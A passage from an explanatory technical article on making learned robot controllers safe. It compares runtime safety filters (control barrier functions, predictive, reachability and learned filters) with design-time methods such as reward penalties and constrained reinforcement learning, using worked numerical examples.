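# Runtime safety filters and design-time training for learned robot controllers

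## The problem and the two places to intervene

A learned robot controller is a program that learns from data how to turn sensor readings into motor commands, instead of following rules written by an engineer as older controllers do. These controllers balance humanoid robots, fly drones and move robot arms around household objects. They can also command motions that cause a collision, a fall or an injury, and the usual training methods do not rule this out.

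Engineers can intervene in two places. They can change the controller before deployment so that it proposes fewer dangerous actions, or they can add a component between the controller and the motors to check each action while the robot runs and override the unsafe ones. They can also do both, and much recent research concerns what happens when they do.

### How a robot learns to act

Control runs in a loop. The *state* is a set of quantities that is enough to predict what happens next. For a warehouse robot, it consists of the robot's own position and speed and those of everything it might hit. The robot rarely has access to the state, so it relies on an *observation*, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape and still leave its mass or friction uncertain. The controller uses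 the observation to pick an *action*, such as a set of joint torques. The robot moves, the sensors read again, and the loop repeats.

The *policy* is the learned function that maps observations to actions. It outputs a *proposed action*, which may differ from the *executed action* that the robot carries out, because another component can override the policy.

Most policies are trained in one of two ways. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes *reinforcement learning* as trial and error. The robot receives a number, the *reward*, after each action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E is the average over possible runs and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the training data are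 pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the algorithm minimises the average mismatch between the policy's actions and the expert's over the demonstrations. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, the large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, also learn largely from demonstrations.

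### Why a good average does not make a robot safe

Both kinds of training optimise an average, which a rare disaster may barely lower. In an invented example, one policy earns a reward of 100 on every run. Another takes a short cut that earns 110 on 999 runs in a thousand, but crashes on the remaining run, for a penalty of 1,000. The second policy averages about 108.9, so it scores higher under reinforcement learning. The designer can reverse the ranking by raising the penalty above 9,890, but that threshold depends on how often the short cut goes wrong, which the designer seldom knows beforehand.

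A more careful formulation, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), maximises expected reward while keeping expected safety cost within a separate budget. The budget limits only the average cost across runs, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this allows rare catastrophic failures in individual runs.

Imitation learning averages the robot's error only over states that the expert visited. A small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, into states that the demonstrations hardly cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. Gao and colleagues conclude that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation.

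Measurements on current policies support this. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated runs of 24 VLA policies against limits on contact force, the tilt of a carried object, the movement of bystander objects and several other quantities. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one. Some limits are strict (moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm counts as a violation), so a run that broke one would not necessarily have hurt someone. Comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute rates. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, but only 72.0% of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

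Other benchmarks with different rules show the same gap. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.90% of all runs completed the task but violated its safety requirement, and adding a generic safety reminder to the instruction helped only a little. In *SafeManip* (2026), failed runs had about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per risky moment as successful ones, so competence does help, but every policy still committed some violations in its successful runs.

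More testing does not fully solve the problem either, because the worst failures may be too rare to show up in tests. After a thousand runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in *The Safety Filter* that statistical assessments can miss extreme events for this reason. Developers of self-driving cars call this difficulty the "long tail".

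### The failure set and the point of no return

Control theorists define safety without averages. They start from the *failure set*, the states that the robot must never reach, such as those in which it overlaps a wall or lies on the floor. A robot that is outside the failure set now is not necessarily safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through an example of this in general form.

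A robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m. At 0.4 m from the wall, the robot has not yet collided, but it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s even with the brakes fully on. Derajić calls such cases *inevitable collision states*. They depend on speed as well as distance; at the same 0.4 m, a robot approaching at 1.7 m/s needs only 0.36 m to stop, so it can still avoid the wall.

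The safe states in this example are those with d ≥ v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it. Under full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so a robot that has room to stop continues to have room until it comes to rest. In general, let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x. A set Ω is *controlled-invariant* if every state x in Ω has some action u for which f(x, u) is also in Ω. If Ω also contains no failure states, it is a *controlled-invariant safe set*, so from any state in it, some sequence of actions avoids failure forever.

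The braking set is also the largest, or *maximal*, safe set for this robot and this wall, since outside it even full braking ends in a collision. Smaller safe sets are easy to find but often useless. For example, all collision-free positions at zero speed form a safe set, but the robot can stay in it only by never moving.

The safe set depends on the assumed braking deceleration of 4 m/s². If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to 1 m, and a robot at 0.7 m will crash even though it is safe under the original model. Designers can allow for this by requiring an action that works under every disturbance within a stated bound. This makes the safe set smaller, and someone still has to choose the bound.

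### Two remedies, four arrangements

A *runtime safety filter* checks each proposed action during operation and modifies or replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose the robot above chooses a new action every tenth of a second. It is 0.6 m from the wall, still moving at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes to hold that speed. The present state is safe, but a tenth of a second later the robot would be 0.4 m from the wall, too close to stop. The filter therefore rejects the proposal and brakes at once, and the robot stops with 0.1 m to spare. The controller that takes over, here full braking, is the *fallback policy*. A filter that rarely intervenes is *permissive*. The least restrictive filter, as Hsu and colleagues define it, overrides only actions that would take the robot out of the maximal safe set. The check does not depend on where the proposal came from, and Derajić notes that one filter can supervise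 a conventional planner, a learned policy or a human operator.

A *design-time method* changes the policy before deployment, by training, verification, repair or fine-tuning. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) separated methods that encourage safe behaviour, for instance by penalising dangerous actions, from methods that certify a learned controller by modifying its output. This division has since become more complicated because a filter can also be present while the policy learns, which researchers call *filtered training*. Four arrangements follow.

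| Arrangement | Filter during training | Filter in operation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ordinary policy, filter added at deployment | No | Yes |
| (b) Policy made safer in training, run alone | No | No |
| (c) Filtered training, filter kept | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Filtered training, filter later removed | Yes | No |

Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, study both arrangements that keep a filter in operation. For arrangement (a), they add a filter to policies that were trained without one to make a humanoid follow reference motions. The filter changes the actions the robot executes and therefore the states it visits, so the policy encounters situations that were not in its training. For arrangement (c), they fine-tune the same policies with the filter on and leave it on afterwards. Oh and colleagues also use arrangement (c), but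 they train the policy with every action filtered from the start, then deploy the policy and filter together.

In arrangement (b), safety depends entirely on the policy, and no other component corrects its errors. In arrangement (d), the filter prevents accidents while the policy explores, and the finished robot runs without it. It is then unclear whether the policy has learned safe behaviour or has acted safely only because the filter corrected it. *Filter dependence* is the loss of safety or performance that appears when a policy trained with a filter runs without it.

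One experimental design can cover every arrangement in the table. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 simulated agents, some with a filter (called "run time assurance" in aerospace) and some without, and then evaluated the agents with the filter on and with it off. Some of the agents trained without a filter received a penalty for each violation, so they are examples of arrangement (b) when they run alone. Real projects can mix the categories further, for example by penalising violations in training and still adding a filter at deployment.

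### What a comparison has to measure

*Violations in training* matter most when the robot learns on real hardware, because each one can break something, whereas a crash in simulation only requires a reset. Oh and colleagues track the cumulative number of violations throughout training, which also shows whether they become less frequent as the policy improves.

*Violations in operation* are harder to reduce to one number. A 201 N contact and a 500 N contact each count as one violation of a 200 N limit, so Fan and colleagues added a severity score to distinguish them. Mohnot and colleagues record how long the robot spends in violation and how often a human operator has to stop a trial.

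Evaluations need to report *task performance* alongside both, because a robot that never moves can have a perfect safety record. The share of runs that both succeed and stay safe is more informative than the success rate or the safety rate alone. If there is a filter, evaluations should also report the size of its corrections, because two robots with equally good safety records may rely on the filter to different degrees.

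Computing time is short at the lowest level of the control loop. Gammelli and colleagues give a figure of around 200 cycles per second for a drone's flight controller, which leaves about 5 milliseconds for everything in a cycle, including any safety check at that level. Design-time methods do their computation before deployment, when hours or days may be acceptable.

Safety rules can change, for example when a customer declares part of the floor off limits. Mohnot and colleagues observe that a policy with safety trained into it generally needs retraining to handle a new constraint, while a filter can enforce constraints that were absent from training. However, somebody has to compute a new safe set for the filter. Oh and colleagues point out that a filter needs computing only once for any number of tasks, provided that the robot's dynamics and the failure set stay the same. A fair comparison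 therefore has to measure the work required for a new task separately from the work required for a new constraint.

Methods also differ in *what can be proved* about them. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a robust guarantee, under which the robot never enters the failure set for any disturbance within a stated bound, from a probabilistic one, under which it stays out with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Each guarantee holds only under its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Many methods offer neither guarantee and are supported only by test results.

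Even good measures give misleading results if methods are compared under unequal conditions. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found that some gave only the safe method easier starting conditions, or tuned its settings and left the baseline's at their defaults. Others made the baseline learn to continue after a crash that no real vehicle would survive. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Many papers also reported results from only one random seed, although training the same algorithm twice can produce noticeably different policies. Hamilton and colleagues used ten seeds for each configuration and tested each finished policy 100 times.

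## How a runtime filter checks and overrides an action

Hsu and colleagues divide every runtime safety filter into a monitor and an intervention, and classify filters by the form of each. Some monitors evaluate a function that measures how safe a state or an action is, while others simulate where the action would lead. Some interventions switch to the fallback policy, while others look for a safe action close to the proposed one.

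In all of these filters, the monitor approves an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards, and the intervention lets only approved actions through. If the fallback policy can keep the robot safe at the start, it can therefore still do so after every step, though the robot may never need it. This holds only if the filter's model of the robot is right.

### Simulating the fallback policy

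The most direct way to find out whether a way out remains is to simulate it. This kind of filter needs the current state, a model of the robot, a fallback policy and a *terminal safe set*, which is a small set of states where the fallback policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely (standing still, for example). It repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one time step.
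2. Continue the simulation with the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps, H.
3. If the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the terminal safe set, execute the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, execute the fallback policy's action.

The robot from the previous section drives at a wall at 2 m/s, chooses an action every tenth of a second and needs 0.5 m to stop. At 0.75 m from the wall, the policy proposes holding speed. The filter simulates one step at that speed, which brings the robot to 0.55 m, and then full braking, which stops it 0.05 m short of the wall, so the filter allows the action. A tenth of a second later, the policy proposes holding speed again. This time the simulated robot starts braking at 0.35 m and hits the wall, so the filter overrides the policy and brakes at once. The robot can still stop in time because the filter checked in the previous cycle that braking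 from 0.55 m would work.

Engineers used the *Simplex architecture*, which switches between an untrusted controller and a simpler, trusted one, long before robots had learned policies. Hsu and colleagues call the version that uses simulation *model predictive shielding*.

A single simulated path is reliable only if the model is accurate. Suppose the brakes deliver anything between 3 and 4 m/s². The filter then has to compute every state that the robot might reach, called the *forward-reachable set*, and check that the whole set avoids failure and ends in the terminal safe set. In the example, the filter must now allow 0.67 m for braking instead of 0.5 m. For places that the robot has not mapped, Hsu and colleagues describe a similar precaution, in which the filter approves an action only if the robot can afterwards stop inside the space that its sensors have already found to be free. If nothing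 else in the building moves, the robot cannot hit an obstacle that it has not yet seen.

This design takes little work before deployment, and a plain simulation takes less computation than forward-reachable sets. However, the filter can be only as permissive as its fallback policy. If the fallback brakes gently, the filter overrides the learned policy much earlier. If the fallback can only brake, the filter also rejects actions after which the robot could have swerved to safety. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reduces this problem by sampling many candidate action sequences, each of which must end in a known safe set. Many robots can reach such a set just by slowing down.

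### Control barrier functions

Switching also discards the whole proposed action, even if only part of it is dangerous. For example, a robot drifting slightly towards the wall as it drives along a corridor would brake to a halt, even though correcting the drift would have been enough.

A *control barrier function* (CBF) allows a smaller correction. It is a function h(x) of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and obeys a limit on how fast it may fall. For every state in the safe set, there must be some action u for which

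ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all, and the robot cannot cross.

Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter executes the one closest to the proposed action uₚ:

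minimise ½‖u − uₚ‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

Many robots are *control-affine*, meaning that their state changes at a rate ẋ = m(x) + B(x)u, where the first term does not depend on the action u and the second is proportional to it. The constraint is then linear in u, which makes the problem a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly.

With only one constraint, the filter does not even need that software, because the solution has a formula. Let ∇h be the gradient of h, and let b = Bᵀ∇h, the direction in which a change of action raises ḣ fastest. Let s be the margin by which the proposed action satisfies the condition:

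s = ∇hᵀ(m + Buₚ) + αh.

If s ≥ 0, the proposed action is acceptable and the filter leaves it alone. If s < 0, the closest acceptable action lies where the margin is exactly zero. The shortest way there runs along b, so u = uₚ + λb for some number λ. (Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian, ½‖u − uₚ‖² − λ(ḣ + αh), to zero gives the same expression.) Adding λb changes the margin from s to s + λ‖b‖², which is zero when λ = −s/‖b‖². The executed action is therefore

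u = uₚ − (s/‖b‖²)b.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) give a more general version in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, with weights that penalize some corrections less than others.

For a worked example, suppose that a wheeled robot's action is simply its velocity, so ẋ = u. The robot is 0.5 m from a wall, h is this clearance, and α is 2 per second. The policy proposes to move at 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 m/s sideways, so uₚ = (1.5, 0.4). Moving towards the wall reduces the clearance and moving sideways does not affect it, so b = (−1, 0). The margin is s = −1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the formula gives

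u = (1.5, 0.4) + 0.5 × (−1, 0) = (1.0, 0.4).

The filter limits the robot's approach speed to α times its distance from the wall. With α = 2, it cuts the speed to 1.0 m/s at 0.5 m and to 0.5 m/s at 0.25 m, leaving the sideways motion unchanged. If the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, the clearance shrinks as 0.5e^(−2t) and never reaches zero. A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 4, the limit at 0.5 m would be 2 m/s, and the filter would not have intervened yet. The robot must also update its action often enough, since holding 1.0 m/s for half a second from 0.5 m away would take it all the way to the wall.

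Most robots cannot change their velocity instantly. If the motors control acceleration, the clearance alone is not a valid barrier function, because no action immediately affects its rate of change (b is zero). The function must also account for speed. The function in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026), for example, compares a robot's distance from an unsafe region with its stopping distance plus a margin. Finding a valid function is the hard part of this design. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods work only for restricted classes of robots and scale poorly to complex ones.

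A robot usually has several constraints, and the filter has to work out which are binding. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derive a formula for each combination of binding constraints and simple tests for whether that combination is the right one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so their filter keeps using the last combination until a test fails. In a simulated aircraft, it searched for a new one at only 8 of 3,000 time steps. The formulas avoid the need for a numerical solver, which is useful in aerospace, where engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario, and in reinforcement learning, where many simulated robots would have to call it at every step. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024)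 instead merges all the constraints into one with a smooth approximation of their minimum. Mestres and colleagues caution that merging can shrink the safe set.

Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. For example, a robot in a narrow corridor may have two people approaching from opposite directions at 1 m/s, each 0.25 m away. With α = 2, neither gap may shrink faster than 0.5 m/s, so the robot would have to move away from both people at 0.5 m/s, which is impossible. Designers often add *slack variables*, which let the robot violate a constraint in exchange for a large penalty in the objective. The optimisation then always has a solution, but that solution may not be safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states that robots that are not control-affine require a harder, non-convex optimisation, which makes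 it difficult to guarantee an answer before the next action is due.

### Predictive safety filters

A CBF filter considers only the current rate of change, and relies on a function that somebody found in advance. A *predictive safety filter* instead searches for a complete escape plan in every cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, pose this as an optimisation over the next N actions:

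minimise ‖uₚ − u₀‖ over the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1), subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), starting from the current state,
- every planned state and action stays within its limits,
- the last state, x_N, lies in the terminal safe set.

The robot executes u₀, and the filter plans again in the next cycle. If some safe plan begins with the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the robot executes the first action of the safe plan that starts closest to the proposed action. The same computation therefore checks the action and, if necessary, replaces it. Since the search covers every plan that the model allows, it can approve an action that leaves the robot room to swerve but not to brake. Wabersich and Zeilinger also restrict the plan to states and actions for which the model is reliable.

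The search can fail even if it succeeded one step earlier. The filter then falls back on the previous plan. The robot has already taken that plan's first action, and the remaining N − 1 actions still lead to the terminal safe set, so the filter solves the same problem with a horizon of N − 1. If the full-length search keeps failing, the horizon shrinks by one each step until the robot reaches the terminal safe set, where a dedicated controller takes over.

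With an imperfect model the robot strays from its plan, so the plan needs room for corrections. Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps. They tighten the limits at step i by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)),

where ε depends on the size of the model error and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback brings the robot back to its plan. In their simulated test, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum up to 180° without passing 185°. They used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and N = 20, which makes the limits at the last step about 38% tighter. The filter solved its problem in real time, and the pendulum was upright after eight attempts without a single violation. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm broke the limits.

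Tightening the constraints protects only against errors no larger than assumed. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even small departures from the assumptions can leave the filter without a valid plan. They add a second optimisation with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the robot back towards states where the original problem is solvable.

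### Reachability filters

The first three designs use whatever safe set the designer can find, while a reachability filter computes the largest possible one. The designer supplies a margin g(x) that is negative inside the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The *safety value* V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts from state x and acts as well as possible under worst-case disturbances, such as wind.

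For the robot that brakes at 4 m/s², V is simply the gap that remains after full braking, d − v²/8. At 2 m/s, V is 0.1 m at a distance of 0.6 m and −0.1 m at 0.4 m. More complicated robots have no such formula, and a computer has to work backwards in time:

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_(k+1)(f(x, u, w)) },

where w is the disturbance and the calculation starts from V = g at the final time. The first term is the present margin. The second is the best margin that the robot can secure from the next step on, whatever the disturbance. The computer repeats the calculation until V stops changing. The maximal safe set consists of the states where V ≥ 0, and the best fallback policy picks the action that leads to the highest worst-case V.

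The filter predicts the next state under the proposed action and the worst disturbance, then looks up V at that state. If V is at least zero, the filter executes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy. This is the least restrictive filter described in the previous section.

The table can become too large to compute because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a robot with two variables needs 10,000 entries, and one with six needs a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. The full quadrotor model that Mestres and colleagues use has twelve (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates), which would need 10²⁴ entries. Researchers have extended the method by splitting a robot into smaller subsystems, starting from better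 initial guesses and building special hardware, but the growth is still exponential.

The four designs divide the work differently between preparation and operation:

| Filter | Work before deployment | Work in each control cycle | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback simulation | Design a fallback policy and a terminal safe set | One simulation of H steps | A model of the robot |
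| CBF | Find a valid barrier function | A formula or a small quadratic program | A model, usually control-affine |
| Predictive | Choose a terminal safe set and tighten the limits | An optimisation over N actions | A model and a bound on its error |
| Reachability | Compute V for the whole state space | A one-step prediction and a look-up | A model and a bound on disturbances |

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) observes that CBF and reachability filters respond quickly but usually cannot accommodate constraints that change during operation. A predictive filter requires more online computation, but it only has to establish safety from the robot's current state. It therefore suits a complex robot that keeps encountering new obstacles, if the onboard computer is fast enough. A reachability table makes more sense for a robot with few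 state variables and fixed constraints.

### Learned filters

When a robot has too many state variables for a table, a neural network can approximate the safety value instead. Researchers often train a *safety critic*, Q(x, u), which estimates how safe the robot will remain if it takes action u in state x and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Training a critic requires experience from a simulator or a robot, but no equations of motion. If the training signal only records whether the robot failed, the critic learns slowly and only from failures. Hsu and colleagues recommend training on the margin g, so that the critic also learns from near misses.

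Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The robot earns a small positive reward for each safe step and a large penalty when it enters the failure set. A fixed penalty would count for less the further away the failure was, because the algorithm discounts later rewards, so they make the penalty grow over time to cancel the discount. With a perfect critic, Q is positive exactly when the action keeps the robot in the safe set. The filter executes the proposed action if

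Q(x, uₚ) > ε,

and otherwise switches to the action with the highest Q. In theory, ε should be zero. Real critics make errors, so Sue and colleagues raise ε until the filter is safe in practice, at the cost of more unnecessary overrides. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds once the critic is imperfect. A higher threshold helps against small errors near the edge of the safe set, but a dangerous action to which the critic gives a very high score will still pass.

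Barrier functions can also be learned. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) train h to be positive in states that a safe expert visited, negative in a layer around them, and to satisfy the CBF condition for the expert's actions. They prove that the result is a valid barrier function if the samples are dense enough. For example, if h can change by at most 2 per metre, is below −0.1 at sampled points in the outer layer, and every point in the layer is within 5 cm of a sample, then h must be negative throughout the layer. The method still requires a known control-affine model. The number of samples needed at a fixed spacing also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the same problem that limits reachability tables. Robey and colleagues explicitly checked all their conditions only in a two-dimensional example.

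Learned filters have nonetheless reached robots far beyond the exact methods. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a robot hand with 16 joints that moves an object from one pose to the next without dropping it. Joint positions and velocities and the object's own motion add up to 44 state variables. They compare three filters in simulation:

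- a critic that switches to a fallback policy when it predicts a drop;
- a critic with a CBF-like rule, which executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies Q(x, u) ≥ βQ(x, u_safe), where u_safe is the fallback policy's action and β sets how early the filter intervenes;
- a *residual* network, which adds a correction δ to the proposed action.

The residual network earns a reward of 1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/n) for each step until the object falls, where δ is the network's correction and n is the number of joints. It therefore earns the most by preventing drops with small corrections. An operator can adjust w during operation to make the network more or less cautious.

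| Filter (simulated rubber duck) | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Critic with switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| Critic with CBF-like rule | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Residual network | 91.3% | 4.5% |

On the real hand, with motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the residual filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. Training the filter took about 4 hours, whereas retraining the policy took roughly 28 to 30 hours for most objects. The filter helped less when the hand relied on a single wrist camera. Drops fell from 88 to 46 overall, but only from 51 to 40 for a wineglass, whose position the system often misjudged.

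The critics' poor results come from one object and may partly reflect how hard critics are to tune. It is debatable whether the residual network is a filter in Hsu and colleagues' sense, since it has no separate monitor. It can adjust every action, and its corrections on the real hand averaged between 7% and 15% of the action limit. It is in effect a second policy whose only task is to avoid drops, and nothing checks its output.

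A learned component can also be combined with a check that does not depend on the component being correct. Hsu and colleagues describe filters in which reinforcement learning produces the fallback policy, and the simulation procedure from the start of this section verifies it in every cycle. A poor fallback policy then causes more interventions but does not make the robot unsafe, as long as the model and its error bounds are correct. The forward-reachable sets used in this check require extra computing time and make the filter more conservative.

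### Chattering

A filter and a policy can also work against each other. Suppose a policy keeps steering a drone towards a boundary. The filter pushes the drone back, which makes the next proposed action safe, so the filter lets it through and the drone returns to the boundary. Engineers call this rapid alternation *chattering*. Filters that switch between two very different actions are especially prone to it, but a CBF filter can also chatter if small fluctuations in the state keep turning a constraint on and off.

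Chattering wears out motors and slows the robot down. It can also be dangerous. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that engineers may not have tested the model with such rapidly changing commands, so its errors can exceed the bounds the filter relies on.

They trace the problem in predictive filters to an objective that minimises only the next correction. The filter does nothing until the last moment and then has to make a large correction. Their version minimises the total over the next M steps,

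Σ wⱼ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0, …, M − 1,

where π(xⱼ) is what the policy would propose in the predicted state xⱼ and wⱼ is a weight. The filter estimates these future proposals by running the policy on its model of the robot. An early, gentle correction now costs less than a series of abrupt ones. In trials on a small Crazyflie drone with M = 10, the average swing near the boundary fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

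A simpler remedy is to penalise every rapid change of action, but this also alters fast manoeuvres that are safe. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) replace the switch with a gradual transition between the policy's action and a safe one. This transition has to begin before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, so the motion is smoother but the filter is less permissive.

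### Deadlock

A filter can also stop the robot permanently, which is called *deadlock*. If a velocity-controlled robot is at the edge of the safe set and the policy proposes driving straight at the obstacle, the CBF formula gives an executed action of zero, because the filter removes the forward motion and the proposal has no sideways motion. The robot stays in place and the policy proposes the same action in the next cycle, so the robot never reaches its goal.

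How serious this is depends on the obstacle's shape. If the robot heads for a goal behind a round pillar, it can stop only at the one point where the goal is exactly behind the pillar's centre. A slight nudge to either side gives the proposed action a sideways component that carries the robot around the pillar. In front of a wide, flat shelf, the sideways component instead pulls a nudged robot back towards the point nearest the goal, so it stays stuck. Control theorists call the first standstill an *unstable equilibrium* and the second a *stable* one. Chen and colleagues note that, when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, one unstable equilibrium is the best this type of filter can achieve.

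Their remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together. They simulate many runs and adjust the controller's gains, α, and the weights on the corrections so that more runs end at the goal. In their obstacle-avoidance simulations, this removed stable equilibria while the robot stayed in the safe set. The method assumes linear dynamics and a linear controller, so it does not apply directly to a neural-network policy. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) warns that CBF filters can also make a previously stable robot circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

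Other remedies change the direction the robot tries to go. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) combines CBFs with *modulation*, a technique that bends the desired motion around an obstacle. In *FORMULA* (2026), which concerns robots that move in formation, the controller temporarily shifts the formation's target when it detects low speed combined with strong safety corrections, leaving the safety constraints in place.

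Two robots that meet at a narrow crossing can also block each other forever if each filter requires its own robot to stay out. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach* avoids this by requiring only that one robot of each pair can still stop before the crossing, which leaves the other free to go. The larger of their two barrier functions, max{h₁, h₂}, must therefore be non-negative. This maximum is not differentiable where h₁ = h₂ and cannot serve as a CBF, so the paper constructs a coupled function to replace it.

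## How training, verification and repair change the policy

Some design-time methods only add a penalty to the reward and guarantee nothing. Others end with a mathematical proof, though so far only for robots with few state variables.

### Penalties in the reward

A designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks a safety rule, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose.

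Suppose that a delivery robot can learn one of two policies. Policy A drives fast, earns 100 per run and crashes in 2% of runs. Policy B drives more carefully, earns 90 and crashes in 0.1% of runs. If each crash costs p, their average scores are

A: 100 − 0.02p
B: 90 − 0.001p

The scores are equal at p = 10/0.019, so training favours B only if the crash penalty is more than about 526. With a penalty of 500, five times the 100 the task is worth, A scores 90 and B scores 89.5, so the robot learns to crash once in fifty runs.

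A much larger penalty causes the opposite problem. A robot that never moves scores zero, which beats B once p exceeds 90,000. In practice, the problem can start at much smaller penalties because an untrained robot crashes often. If it crashes in half of its early runs, even p = 526 subtracts an average of 263 per run, more than the maximum reward for the task. The robot may then settle on standing still before it learns to drive safely.

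When crashes are rare, the learner also gets little data on what to avoid. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that a policy that seldom experiences the consequences of unsafe actions learns slowly and unstably. Designers can also penalise near misses, but each extra penalty needs its own weight.

If a customer adds a safety rule after deployment, the designer has to write a new penalty, balance it against the existing ones and retrain the policy.

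### A budget instead of a price

A CMDP replaces the price of a crash with a limit on how often crashes may happen:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c is its expected total safety cost and d is the budget. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, J_c is simply the crash rate. Most people find it easier to name an acceptable crash rate than a price.

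With a budget of 1%, policy A is too dangerous and policy B is well within the limit. However, the best solution is to use both. If the robot picks A at random in a fraction q of its runs, the budget requires

0.02q + 0.001(1 − q) ≤ 0.01,

so q can be as high as 0.009/0.019, or 47%. The mixture earns about 94.7 per run, compared with 90 for B alone. This is a correct solution to the CMDP, and a perfect algorithm would find it.

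Over 10,000 runs, the robot would use A about 4,737 times and crash in 95 of those runs. It would crash about five more times while using B, for a total of 100, the most the budget permits. But anyone who meets the robot during a run with A faces a 2% risk of a crash, twice the stated limit. The overall rate stays within the limit because B's low crash rate offsets A's high one, so making B safer would let the robot use A more often. If B never crashed, the robot could use A half the time.

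A smaller budget reduces the problem. A's share falls to 21% at a budget of 0.5%, and to zero at 0.1%. Oh and colleagues describe the requirement that a robot never fail as the limiting case of a zero budget, which neither A nor B could meet. They also mention CMDP variants that limit the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average cost over the worst runs. For a single yes-or-no event such as a crash, this amounts to a smaller budget. For example, limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of runs to 0.5 allows a crash rate of 0.5%.

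### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods turn the budget back into a price, but the algorithm looks for the right price itself. They combine reward and cost into one objective,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the current price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward.
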